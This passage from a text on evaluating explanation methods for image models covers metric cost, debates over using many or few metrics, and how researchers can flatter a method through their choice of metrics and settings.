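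By contrast, removing the redundant metrics saves almost no time. Complexity takes 0.14 seconds, and Avg-Sensitivity can reuse the maps from Max-Sensitivity. The main benefit is that an average no longer double-counts what these metrics measure.

These times depend heavily on the code and settings. The graphics processor never ran at more than half its capacity, and Faithfulness Correlation takes longer with more random subsets. If its running time is proportional to the number of subsets, an evaluator could use 16 times as many in the time that Faithfulness Estimate takes, which would reduce the sampling noise.

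Counting model runs gives a fairer comparison across computers. In the benchmark by Gevaert and colleagues, Sensitivity-n uses 100 runs per map and Infidelity uses 1,000. Max-Sensitivity reruns the explanation method 50 times, so the number of model runs depends on the method. For RISE, which uses 4,000 masks by default, that would mean 200,000 model runs for one image. Max-Sensitivity also requires the method's code, whereas a faithfulness metric such as Deletion can score a saved map.

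### Many metrics or a few?

Researchers disagree about whether a small set is a good idea at all. Klein and colleagues argue that using only one or two metrics for each property makes the result depend too much on which ones the evaluator picked. They recommend using many diverse metrics and summarising them in a particular way:

1. Standardise each metric's scores and take the median for each combination of dataset and model.
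2. Average these medians for each explanation method, and rank the methods on each metric separately.
3. Report each method's mean rank, median rank and the standard deviation of its ranks.

The standard deviation is the most useful part of this scheme. Integrated Gradients has a mean robustness rank of 8.3 out of 17 on images, which looks average. But its median rank is 11.5, and its large standard deviation shows that its rank varies widely between metrics.

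A large set of metrics isn't necessarily diverse, though. Six of LATEC's 11 faithfulness metrics remove or restore features in order of importance, so such tests carry more than half of the weight in the mean rank. Klein and colleagues reduce the influence of any single metric, but they don't correct for several metrics using the same procedure.

In the vision-transformer study, Stassin and colleagues call it "unfounded" to measure a property by averaging its metrics, because the metrics use different numerical scales and produce conflicting rankings. Averaging ranks, as Klein and colleagues do, solves the problem of scale but not the conflict. Without an average, the evaluator has several rankings and no rule for choosing between them, and Stassin and colleagues acknowledge that how to choose remains an open question.

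Shanklin and colleagues partly answer this question, because someone who knows an explanation's purpose can often say which ranking matters. This works best when the explanation has a specific purpose, as in a credit notice. A benchmark such as LATEC serves readers with many purposes, so it has a better reason to include many metrics. However, it would help those readers more by showing each cluster's result than by giving one average.

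Gevaert and colleagues recommend running a new benchmark for each use case. They support this with a comparison of DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, a slower method based on it. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP scored better on 60% to 80% of the images under most metrics. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10, and on handwritten digits DeepLIFT scored better on most images under almost every metric. Someone who chose DeepSHAP for digits because of its ImageNet results would be using a slower method that usually scores worse there.

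Klein and colleagues seem to contradict this, since they found that rankings of methods usually carry over well between datasets and models of the same data type, provided the datasets don't differ too much in size or character. They make exceptions for class-activation methods and LRP. Gevaert and colleagues also found fewer differences among their three datasets of large images. The two studies are compatible if an existing benchmark is a reasonable guide for similar images, but a new test is needed when moving from photographs to tiny digits or medical scans.

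### Choosing metrics that flatter a method

Researchers who can choose their metrics can also produce a flattering result more easily. Suppose a new explanation method is exactly as good as four competitors, so it has a one-in-five chance of ranking first on any given metric. If its inventors try six unrelated metrics, it has a 74% chance of ranking first on at least one. They could report only that metric without stating anything false.

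Redundant metrics create the opposite temptation, which is to present one result as several. If all six metrics gave the same ranking, the chance of a win would stay at 20%, but a method that won by luck would win on all six.

Changing a metric's settings can favour one explanation method as effectively as changing the metric. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) treated the evaluation as a target for an adversarial attack. They searched for innocent-looking settings that would change its outcome, and produced large changes across several datasets, models and explanation methods. Researchers usually copy settings from similar studies because testing every combination would take too long, so a reader is unlikely to notice settings chosen to favour one method.

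Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods across many settings instead of one. In the earlier two-pixel example, ranking across the black and white baseline values gives a tie. Someone who wants to favour one method would gain much less from picking a single convenient setting, but could still influence the result by choosing which settings to include, for example five dark colours and one light one.

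Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, warn of both intentional and unintentional manipulation, including explanations optimised to score well on particular metrics without reflecting how the model works. A researcher does a mild version of this by adjusting a method until its Deletion score improves and then reporting that score.

The best protection is to fix the metrics, settings and averaging procedure before scoring the new method, and to publish the results for all of those metrics. Researchers should also leave the new method out of the correlation analysis used to select the metrics. Otherwise its inventors could drop an unfavourable metric as "redundant" when the only method it ranked differently was their own.
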